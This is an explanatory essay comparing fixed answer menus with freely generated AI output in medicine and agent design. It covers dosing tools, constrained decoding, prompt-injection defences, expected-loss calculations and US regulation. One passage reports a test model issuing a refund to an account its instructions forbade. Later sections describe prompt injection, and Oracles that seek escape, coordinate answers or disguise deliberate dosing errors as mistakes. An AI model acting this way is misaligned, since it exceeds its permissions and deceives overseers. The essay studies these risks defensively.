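An entry that takes 6 hours to build, stays in use for 3 years and needs 2 hours of upkeep a year averages 4 hours of work a year. If it saves 10 minutes per case, it breaks even at 24 cases a year. A rarer case may still justify an entry if the patient can't wait for an expert. The new entry needs the same checks as the rest of the menu, because 24 doctors may have given the same answer out of habit, and a generated answer that nobody complained about may still have been wrong.

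The log will not contain forced choices that nobody noticed, because they look like ordinary selections. To find them, someone has to review cases that the system did not flag. The final phase of Doctronic's contract provides for a monthly review of 5% to 10% of renewals. If the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 5 of them don't suit the patient, a random 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9⁵), and a 5% sample has a 23% chance. Over three months, the chance with a 10% sample rises to 79%. Reviewers can recognise such a case only if they have information that the AI lacked, such as the patient's health record or a recent blood test.

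## Entries with blanks, and AI agents limited to approved actions

Some menu entries have blanks. When Doctronic's AI renews a prescription, it fills in one of 192 drugs and one of three durations. A person could check all 576 combinations one by one. An entry that reads "give X mg of Y" restricts a model much less if the model can write any number for X, because the reviewer has checked only the wording, not what fills the blanks. For a 15 kg child, the entry would allow 30 mg of midazolam as well as 3 mg.

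A wrong word can be as dangerous as a wrong number. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, give the example of methotrexate capsules that a doctor prescribes at 20 mg once a week. If someone copies this as 20 mg once a day, the patient could die. Both versions fit the template "take [dose] by mouth [frequency]".

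The protection the template gives therefore depends on how its blanks are filled. If software copies a value from a table, people can check the table in advance. If a model picks from a short list, they at least know every value it could pick. If the model can write anything, the approved words around the blank give very little protection.

### MEDIC's directions

Pais and colleagues describe MEDIC, a system that Amazon Pharmacy built to fill such blanks. Doctors often write directions in abbreviations or incomplete sentences. A technician retypes them for the patient, and a pharmacist checks the result. MEDIC suggests a wording to the technician in three steps:

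1. Software applies hundreds of rules from pharmacists to expand abbreviations and correct common errors.
2. A small language model labels the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. It can only mark words that are already there.
3. Ordinary software puts the parts in a fixed order and takes some missing ones from a drug catalogue.

MEDIC makes no suggestion if a part conflicts with the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet. It also stops if a part has two values, a dose has no verb, the frequency is missing, or a tablet or capsule has no dose.

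The researchers compared MEDIC's suggestions for 1,200 past prescriptions with those of models that wrote the whole direction. Reviewers counted suggestions that would have caused a *near miss*, an error the pharmacist catches before the medicine reaches the patient. A version of T5, an older generative model, was trained on 1.5 million directions and had 1.51 times as many of these suggestions as MEDIC. The best set-up of Claude (a version from 2023 or earlier) had 4.38 times as many as MEDIC.

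MEDIC did better than T5 because it declined the hard cases. T5 had 1.51 times as many near misses as MEDIC overall, but only 0.58 times as many on the roughly 80% of prescriptions for which MEDIC made suggestions. The remaining 0.93 (1.51 − 0.58) came from the 20% that MEDIC declined, so T5's error rate there was roughly six times as high. T5's confidence scores were misleadingly high on those cases, so a confidence threshold would not have replaced the fixed rules. The best system in this test would have used T5 to write the directions and MEDIC's rules to determine when to decline. The comparison favors MEDIC, because a declined case counts as free of errors even though a technician then has to type the direction by hand.

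In live use, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% interval 26% to 40%) compared with the pharmacy's previous software. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy could have contributed. Near misses include only errors that pharmacists caught, so the result doesn't show how many errors reached patients. But technicians accepted more suggestions and edited them less, as one would expect if the suggestions had improved.

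MEDIC's rules might not stop the methotrexate error, because "once daily" is a valid frequency for most capsules and the catalogue has only some of the correct values for each drug. A separate function compares the technician's text with the doctor's original and flags differences. It caught 95.1% of a set of past near misses, although Pais and colleagues report that it did not match that figure in live use.

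### Doximity's tool registry

Doximity Ask, which answers doctors' questions, gives its model more freedom. *How Doximity Ask Answers Clinical Questions* (Mullie, 2026) explains that the model composes the answer but has to get doses, clinical scores and citation details from a fixed registry of tools. The dose lookup is there to prevent invented doses, the calculators to prevent wrong scores, and the bibliography service to prevent references to papers that don't exist.

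The model still has to choose the tool and supply the inputs, so it could look up the adult dose when the patient is a child. It could also attach a correct dose to the wrong drug when it writes the answer. To prevent that mismatch, the model can leave a placeholder for software to fill with the drug and dose together.

Mullie, Doximity's head of clinical AI, reports that physicians rated the system 4.6 out of 5 on average in a blinded audit of 50 real conversations. That average combines accuracy with citations, strength of evidence and how well the answers expressed uncertainty, so it is not a test of the registry. Fifty conversations are also too few to rule out a dosing error rate of several percent.

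### Valid form and wrong values

Software can force a model to fill in a form correctly, at least as far as the format goes. The technique is called *constrained decoding*. The operator writes a schema, which lists the form's fields and what each may contain. *ExtractBench* (2026) explains that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a mode that turns such a schema into a grammar. Before the model produces each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar permits and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It then scales up the rest:

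new probability = old probability ÷ total probability of all permitted tokens

Suppose a field for the route of a drug permits only "nose", "muscle" and "vein", and each is one token. The model gives them probabilities of 30%, 15% and 5%, and the other 50% goes to words that don't belong in the field. After the software removes those words, the probabilities become 60%, 30% and 10%, so the model always names a permitted route. If "muscle" is correct, the chance of naming it has doubled to 30%, but the chance of naming a wrong permitted route has also doubled, to 70%.

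*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that constrained decoding never lowers the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, the model's reasoning and the expected format stay the same and the schema permits the correct answer. In tests of open models, ruling out impossible values improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. If the schema leaves out the correct answer, however, the model is forced to choose a wrong one.

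An output can follow the required format and still contain many wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extract information from text into a set format. GPT-5.4 followed the format 99.9% of the time but got only 82.5% of the values right, and the best model got 83.0%. The scoring was strict, since "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American", and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could. But some errors were real and hard to spot, such as when a meeting had discussed customers aged 15 to 35 and a model wrote "25 to 35". Enforcing the format changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points in the three models where this was tested.

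Small models can get worse when software enforces the format. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement cut the share that were also correct from 91.5% to 48.0%. In one entry, a 30-minute meeting became 180 minutes long. This seems to conflict with the proof, because a constraint that doesn't block any outputs shouldn't change them. The enforced grammar was probably stricter than the test of validity, perhaps about spacing or the order of the fields, and pushed the model away from the format it would have used.

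Constrained decoding is still useful for errors of form. In Chavan (2026), *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, it fixed receipts on which small models had written prices as text instead of numbers. On another task, it got a model to include a required email, but the body of the email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a schema did not affect correctness for models whose output was already valid.

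A required field can also make a model invent a value. *ExtractBench* points out that a model writing freely can skip a field it has trouble with, but under constrained decoding it has to fill in the whole form. If a dosing form requires a weight and the notes don't mention one, the model has to make one up. So the form should allow "unknown", and the software should stop when it gets that answer, as MEDIC does when the frequency is missing.

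Including a "None" option may not be enough to make a small model recognise when no tool fits. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) restricted models with up to 4 billion parameters to a list of ten tools plus "None". The models became better at picking the right tool when there was one, but in four of six comparisons they became worse at recognising that no tool fitted, by up to 29.5 points.

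### Agents that pick from approved actions

An AI agent is a model that acts through software, for example by searching files, sending messages or issuing refunds. A wrong action can do damage before anyone sees it. Agents also read emails and web pages written by strangers, who can plant text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes several defences, the strictest of which is the *action-selector pattern*. The model reads the user's request and picks one or more actions from a fixed list written by the developers. Ordinary code carries them out, and the results go to the user without returning to the model. For example, a shop's chatbot might be able only to send a link to the customer's last order or point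 to the page for changing a password.

Text planted in a file or a database can't influence this model, because the model never reads it. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. The user's own message can still mislead the model, for instance if it includes text pasted from elsewhere, but the worst result is an approved action the user didn't want.

The action-selector pattern makes an agent much less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant asked to find all tax-related documents and put them in one folder. A language model would be good at this because it can recognise a tax document whatever its name, but under this pattern it can't look inside the files. The developers would have to write a command for finding tax documents. The agent also can't adapt to what it finds. For example, it can't check whether an order has shipped and then choose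 between cancelling it and arranging a return, unless the developers have coded that decision.

A compromise is to let results return to the model in a very restricted form, so that the menu limits what the agent learns as well as what it does. For the tax documents, a separate copy of the model could read each file and answer only yes or no, and ordinary code would move the files marked yes. Planted text in one file could get that file misfiled, but it could not affect other files or start a new action.

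### Approved actions that do harm together

Checking each action separately doesn't make every sequence safe. A single dose of midazolam from Los Angeles County's list may be right for a seizing child, but choosing that entry four times in a row could stop the child's breathing. In a similar example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, searching for a file and moving a file are each harmless, but together they can put private documents in a public folder.

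An agent with 20 approved actions can combine them into 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different five-step sequences, far too many to check one by one. Developers therefore have to write rules about sequences. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares each action an agent proposes with a record of the agent's earlier actions. In the paper's customer-service tests, the agent may look up an order only after the customer has given their identity, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

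The system raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules from 77.4% to 100%, and GPT-5's from 83.7% to 100%. The share of tasks they completed within the rules rose by 3.4 and 4.5 percentage points, respectively. The 100% is expected because the software blocks any action that breaks a rule, but it applies only to rules that someone has written down. Newer models may break fewer rules without the system.

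*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most defences that come with agents still check one action or one prompt at a time. Some newer systems check the order of actions. *Sapien* (2026) uses approved sequences as a kind of menu, and permits an action only if adding it to what the agent has already done matches the start of an approved sequence. *MENTOR* (2026) also tells a blocked agent which action has to come first, so that it can continue the task. Commercial products have simpler versions. Kharrat and van Leuken describe scripts in Salesforce's guide to its Agentforce software that require an identity check whatever the customer types.

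A single approved action can be harmful if it contains a blank. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, a customer asked for a refund to a different account from the one used to pay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund, although its instructions prohibited it. Issuing a refund was an approved action, but the account was a blank that the model could fill in. The remedy was a rule that compares the refund account with the one on the order.

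Free text is harder to restrict, because no simple rule separates safe messages from unsafe ones. If an agent is allowed to message a patient's doctor, the developers can fix the recipient but not the content, which planted text could change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a chatbot passing a patient's symptoms to a doctor should fill in a form with no open-ended text fields, which leaves no room for planted instructions. However, the doctor won't receive any symptom that the form doesn't include.

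### Answer lists for a model that may be untrustworthy

A model might also mislead people deliberately if training has given it goals its developers didn't intend. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an extreme case, in which an *Oracle* (an AI that can only answer questions) is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape human control, and could persuade people to release it by sending the right message. No one could safely read whatever such a system chose to write. But if it can only pick from a list of answers, none of which would lead to its release, it can't send that message, however intelligent it is.

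The length of the list limits how much information a choice can convey. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a choice among n entries conveys at most log₂ n bits:

| Answer | Most it can convey |
|--|--|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| One of PediDOSE's 4 doses | 2 bits |
| One of Curai's 187 replies | 7.5 bits |
| One of 1,024 entries | 10 bits |
| 300 tokens of free text, from a vocabulary of 50,000 | About 4,700 bits |

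One choice from a menu of 1,024 entries conveys at most 10 bits, slightly more than a single character of ordinary computer text, so it seems unlikely to persuade anybody of anything. But a hundred such choices can convey 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters. An operator can also double the total without noticing by displaying the model's confidence to three decimal places, which adds about 10 bits to every choice.

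Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of how safe answers could add up to a dangerous one. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each half would be safe, but the two Oracles might produce halves that are dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding each answer before asking for the next, so that neither Oracle gains anything by cooperating. A single Oracle should likewise care only about its reward for the current answer. These conditions would be hard to meet in a hospital, where a system might choose thousands of doses a day and nobody could establish whether each one was right before the next patient needed treatment.

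Some questions are also unsuitable because answering them changes the outcome. If an Oracle names the share whose price will rise most, investors may buy it and make the prediction come true. An untrustworthy Oracle could therefore choose the outcome instead of predicting it.

The main objection to relying on such a list is that a model can do harm by choosing among entries that all look harmless. Limiting how much information the model can output makes it harder for it to persuade people or pass on secrets, but a harmful choice may need very little information. Every entry on PediDOSE's menu is correct for some child, and choosing one conveys only 2 bits. Yet a selector could give a one-year-old the 10 mg dose for a 12-year-old, which is eight times the right amount.

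Armstrong and O'Rourke deal with this by rewarding the Oracle for good answers, which works only if someone can tell which answers were good. When there is no obvious standard, they suggest a comparison. If the question is which research project to fund, for example, people could fund both the Oracle's choice and a random one, and base the reward on the difference in results. But a doctor can't give one child two different doses and compare the results. A hospital could compare the model's choices with a pharmacist's on a random sample of cases, but a model could disguise a deliberately wrong dose as an ordinary mistake by picking the dose for the next age band up or down.

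The operator of a menu can at least work out the worst case in advance, by considering what would happen if each entry went to the patient it suits least. For PediDOSE, the worst case is the eightfold overdose. Software could prevent it by looking up the dose itself, using the child's date of birth from a record that the model can't change, so that the model has nothing to choose. Without such a record, the system could require a person to look at the child before anyone gives the 10 mg dose.

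## Deciding between a menu and runtime generation

A menu fails when it has no suitable entry, and runtime generation fails when the model generates a wrong answer. A designer can estimate how often each failure happens and how much harm it does, then choose the design with the lower average harm per case.

### Expected loss

The comparison needs six numbers:

| Term | Meaning |
|--|--|
| c | Coverage, the share of cases for which the menu has a suitable entry |
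| m | Share of covered cases that still end in a wrong answer, because the entry is wrong or the selector chose the wrong one |
| q | Share of off-menu cases that get a forced choice |
| g | Error rate of runtime generation over all cases |
| L | Cost of a wrong answer |
| A | Cost of abstaining |

The average loss per case is then:

menu: c·m·L + (1 − c)·(q·L + (1 − q)·A)

runtime generation: g·L

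The first part of the menu's loss comes from covered cases that go wrong. The second comes from off-menu cases. The system gives a share q of these an entry that doesn't fit, with a loss of L each, and declines the rest, with a loss of A each. L and A can be in dollars, days of illness or any other unit, because only their ratio affects the choice.

The larger model tested by Ocampo Osorio and colleagues provides realistic numbers. When the researchers supplied the values, their library answered 40% of the cases without an error and declined the others, so c = 0.4, m = 0 and q = 0. The model's own programs, given the formula as well, returned a wrong answer in 8.8% of cases and no valid answer in 0.7%. Counting both as errors makes g = 0.095:

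menu: 0.6 × A

runtime generation: 0.095 × L

The menu alone is better only if a wrong answer is more than about 6.3 times as bad as no answer (L ÷ A > 0.6 ÷ 0.095). Counting the 0.7% as abstentions changes this threshold only slightly.

Using the library when it has an answer and the model's programs when it doesn't gives an 8.9% error rate. On these figures, this is always better than using the programs for everything. It is worse than abstaining when the library has no answer if a wrong answer is more than about 6.7 times as bad as an abstention (0.6 ÷ 0.089).

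The 6.7 doesn't depend on coverage. Abstaining and generating differ only in what happens to off-menu cases, so generation is better there if:

error rate on off-menu cases × L < A

The programs failed on 14.9% of the off-menu cases, and 1 ÷ 0.149 is 6.7. This figure doesn't depend on the library's coverage, which was 40% because of how the researchers built the test. If the library covered 90% of cases and the programs were as accurate as before on both menu and off-menu cases, the menu alone would beat the programs alone at any ratio above 3.7, down from 6.3.

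The off-menu error rate matters far more. When the larger model had to find the values and recall the missing formulas itself, it failed on roughly 63% of off-menu cases, so abstaining was better whenever a wrong answer was more than about 1.6 times as bad as no answer. If a model got only 2% of those cases wrong, abstaining would be better only when a wrong answer was more than 50 times as bad as no answer.

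### Forced choices and delay

This table gives the loss per 100 cases, measured in abstentions:

| A wrong answer costs | Menu alone | Programs alone | Library first | Menu alone, q = 0.2 | Library first, q = 0.2 |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 2 abstentions | 60 | 19 | 18 | 72 | 38 |
| 6.5 abstentions | 60 | 62 | 58 | 126 | 124 |
| 20 abstentions | 60 | 190 | 178 | 288 | 383 |

If a fifth of off-menu cases get a forced choice, those choices alone produce wrong answers in 12% of all cases. The programs are wrong in 9.5%, so they are better than the menu however bad a wrong answer is. Even if only a tenth get a forced choice (q = 0.1), the menu is better only when a wrong answer is more than about 15 times as bad as an abstention.

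Trying the library first doesn't prevent errors on off-menu cases, because a case sent to the wrong formula never reaches the fallback. The library-first approach loses its small advantage over the programs once more than about 1% of off-menu cases are forced into a library formula. In the test, every case was labelled with the calculation it needed, so the software could always tell whether the library covered it. Real requests don't come with these labels, so a selector will sometimes misjudge whether the library covers them. Jev, the decision model, failed to choose "none" in about a third of the questions where it was the correct answer.

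The rule treats every forced choice as a full error, which is too strict when a 40 kg child gets the dose for 36 kg. A designer should leave close matches like this out of q.

A depends on how much harm a delay does. In a cardiac arrest, abstaining may mean two minutes on the phone to a doctor. Siebert and colleagues cite an estimate that each minute saved raises the odds of survival by 9%, so a two-minute delay would lower the odds by about 16%. If that makes an abstention half as bad as a wrong dose, the first row of the table applies, and the menu alone loses about three times as much as either alternative. For a repeat prescription that a doctor can approve tomorrow, a wrong answer could easily be 20 times as bad as a delay, which makes abstaining much better than generating. A hospital can also lower A by keeping a doctor on call.

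Some wrong answers do far more harm than others, so it is better to group cases by their stakes and apply the rule to each group separately. This may lead to a different design for each group.

### Questions for a designer

Few designers will know all six numbers, but they can usually answer questions that show which ones are large.

| Question | Term | Emergency dose | Patient's open question | Refund |
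|--|--|--|--|--|
| Can people list and check the right answers? | c, m | Yes | No | Yes, apart from the amount and account |
| Do cases repeat? | c | Yes | The topics do, the details don't | Yes |
| Can the system tell when nothing fits? | q | For weight, yes; for kidney failure, often not | Rarely | Usually |
| Can someone undo a mistake? | L | Rarely | Only before the patient acts on it | Sometimes |
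| Is there time to reach a person? | A | Rarely | Usually | Yes |
| Does the world change faster than the menu? | m | Usually not | Often | Occasionally |

Repetition affects how much work each case takes as well as how many cases a menu covers. The rule leaves out the work of building the menu, so it makes menus look slightly better than they are when cases rarely repeat.

The last question also has a rough numerical answer:

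share of time an entry is out of date ≈ time needed to update it ÷ time between changes

If a recommended dose changes every two years and a service takes a month to replace all its cards, the listed dose is out of date about 4% of the time. If the right answer changes every week, a menu that takes a month to update is nearly always wrong. Runtime generation avoids this problem only if the model can look up the current answer.

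### Three cases

In an emergency, both a wrong dose and no dose can kill a child, so the ratio of L to A is low and abstaining is a poor fallback. But wrong answers also do great harm in absolute terms, so the best use of effort is to raise coverage and keep errors on covered cases low. This is feasible because the same few drugs and weights recur. For a weight between or just beyond the table's bands, software can run a verified formula within its stated limits. A generated dose makes sense only when neither the table nor the formula applies and no doctor can answer in time, and software should still check it against a safe range for the child's weight.

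Suppose a parent asks whether to repeat a dose of fever medicine that a child vomited up after ten minutes. Nobody could list every version of this question, with its different drugs, delays and illnesses. A menu of replies would cover few of them, and the model would probably often have to pick a poor match, because several entries would mention fever and vomiting. The model should therefore compose the explanation, but take the dose from a formula after asking for the child's weight and the drug's strength. If the parent later mentions that the child is hard to wake, a fixed reply telling them to call an ambulance is safer than newly generated advice.

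*An agent issuing refunds.* Here the model can talk freely to the customer as long as ordinary software restricts what it does. The list of actions is short, a person can review a doubtful request the next day, and the software can take the account number from the original order. The expected-loss rule can also set a limit on the amount. If a wrong refund loses the whole amount and a review costs A, the agent should issue refunds without review up to:

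A ÷ error rate

With a review cost of $5 and an error rate of 2%, the limit is $250. The error rate has to be measured on the customers the agent will serve. A rate measured on honest customers is far too low, because somebody who finds a false story that works can repeat it and tell others. A cap on total refunds per customer would limit the loss from one person repeating the story, but it would not stop others from using it.

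### The arguments for more and less freedom

The best argument for runtime generation concerns people who can't get an answer from a menu. If the nearest doctor has no appointments for weeks, they may get no care at all when the software refuses to answer, and A is large. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made a similar argument in its November 2026 roadmap for clinical AI. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes the department's view that people should weigh AI's risks against the "delayed access, inconsistent quality, and avoidable errors of the status quo". PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), which reports on a workshop of health systems, insurers, developers and officials, likewise presents increasingly autonomous care, such as AI that prescribes blood pressure drugs on its own, as critical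 for filling workforce gaps and expanding access. The argument gets stronger as models improve, because g falls with each new generation of models, while a menu improves only when somebody edits it.

According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, the American Medical Association's (AMA) framework for AI agents requires them to earn clinical authority through evidence. Loading Dose AI, a newsletter for clinicians, reports in *Ten AI uses in anesthesia. Two are ready for cautious use* (2026) that the AMA has since adopted a position that AI may assist at a physician's direction but cannot hold a licence. The AMA represents doctors, who have a professional interest in that conclusion, but the argument for putting the burden of proof on the AI doesn't depend on it, because even a long test can miss a model's rarest and worst errors, whereas people can read every entry on a menu.

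Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, offer a more detailed version of restriction. They define five levels of autonomy for clinical AI:

| Level | What the AI does |
|--|--|
| A0 | Provides information |
| A1 | Gives advice |
| A2 | Prepares an action that a person must approve for that patient |
| A3 | Carries out certain actions within set bounds, without approval for each patient |
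| A4 | Manages care and adapts it over time |

Liu and Liu assign a level to each task and action, not to a whole product. Under this scheme, Doctronic's renewals would move from about A2, while a physician reviews each one, to A3 in the later phases, and its conversation with the patient could have a different level. Liu and Liu also propose that a system withhold an action, or drop to a lower level, when the conditions that justified it no longer hold. For example, a system might renew metformin by itself only if it has a recent kidney test result. They treat higher levels as optional and acknowledge that their worked examples don't show that any system is safe. The scheme still has an advantage over a single verdict on AI autonomy, since the consequences of errors and delays differ so much between tasks.

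Much of the disagreement depends on what happens after the system declines to answer. The case for restriction is strong when a doctor is available within the hour. If nobody is available, a model that is usually right may be better than nothing, even if it would be a bad replacement for the doctor. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend using a verified library where one exists, generated programs elsewhere, and abstention where neither can be trusted. That is sensible, but deciding when to trust the programs requires estimates of L and A, which can't be derived from their accuracy figures.

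### What US rules ask of each design

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains when software that advises health professionals counts as a medical device and so comes under the agency's oversight. The guidance is not binding, but the criteria come from a 2016 law. Software is not a device if it meets all four:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
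2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

None of these depends on whether the software picks an answer from a menu or composes one. The user, the time available and the explanation matter more:

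| Software | FDA's position |
|--|--|
| Gives a doctor a list of treatment options based on guidelines | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Recommends one antibiotic, when only one option is appropriate | The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules if the other criteria are met |
| Uses a scoring formula to tell a doctor whether to start a drug for a suspected stroke | Device |
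| Calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose for the patient | Device |

The second row is new. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA previously expected a list of options, and critics thought this forced developers to invent choices when guidelines pointed to one best treatment. The change especially helps dosing tools, because a menu with two doses for the same child would be worse than one with a single dose.

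At a public meeting in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explained that software using a language model may also meet the fourth criterion if it gives professionals enough information to review the basis for its recommendations. This is easier with a menu, because its builders can attach the guideline, its version and the reasoning to each entry once and have someone check them. A model generates its explanation along with its answer, so the explanation can also be wrong, and a doctor has to check that the cited source supports the advice. The FDA also recommends that the software alert the user to missing or unexpected inputs, which would help with forced choices in either design.

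The fourth criterion is hardest to meet in emergencies. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when there is no time to consider anything else. Software that gives a paramedic a dose for a seizing child would therefore probably count as a device, even if it only ran a checked formula. Use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, as the FDA official pointed out, because some decisions there allow time for review. The guidance covers software, so it does not apply to a printed card.

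This puts the heaviest regulatory burden on the tools that paramedics need most urgently. The concern behind it is reasonable, because a paramedic in a hurry is unlikely to catch the software's mistake. That is also a reason to favour a dose that somebody checked beforehand, but the four criteria don't include prior checking. The FDA could still consider it when reviewing the device.

Software that advises patients or their carers is also a device, however it produces the advice. The guidance refers developers to older policies under which the FDA does not enforce its rules on some lower-risk software. The guidance does not mention chatbots, so it is unclear how the FDA would treat a general-purpose chatbot that answers the parent's question about fever medicine. None of these rules applies to the refund agent.

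The HHS roadmap could favour runtime generation over menus. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run the largest public health insurance programmes, posted it on November 13, 2026. It sets a "better than today" standard for safety and effectiveness. Bettelheim reports that it would start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy if the evidence supports it. Loading Dose AI adds that the FDA may judge some AI devices by their competency, much as hospitals assess physicians. This approach suits a model whose possible answers can't all be listed. A menu could also pass, but having checked every entry would bring its builders no obvious benefit. The roadmap is eight pages long and creates no legal requirements, so its effect depends heavily on how the agencies apply it.

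Improving on current practice is a sensible minimum for a model but a poor way to choose a design, so a regulator should also compare the model with the best menu available. Michigan's paramedics got 34.7% of children's doses wrong when they worked them out themselves. A model with a 9.5% error rate would easily beat that, yet paramedics using the Swiss app made errors in only 5.7% of preparations. These figures illustrate the point but aren't directly comparable, because they come from different tasks.

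The roadmap also proposes paying for AI by results in areas such as chronic disease and prevention. That could give companies a reason to avoid both kinds of failure, since a patient whom the software turns away doesn't get better either. According to Loading Dose AI, the roadmap has only two sentences on liability and expects clearer pathways to settle who is responsible. The AMA wants vendors to be liable when a defective product causes harm despite a physician's sound judgement. A vendor will tend to abstain too often if it has to pay for wrong answers but not for harm to the patients it turns away, and too little if it earns a fee for every renewal and pays for few of its mistakes.
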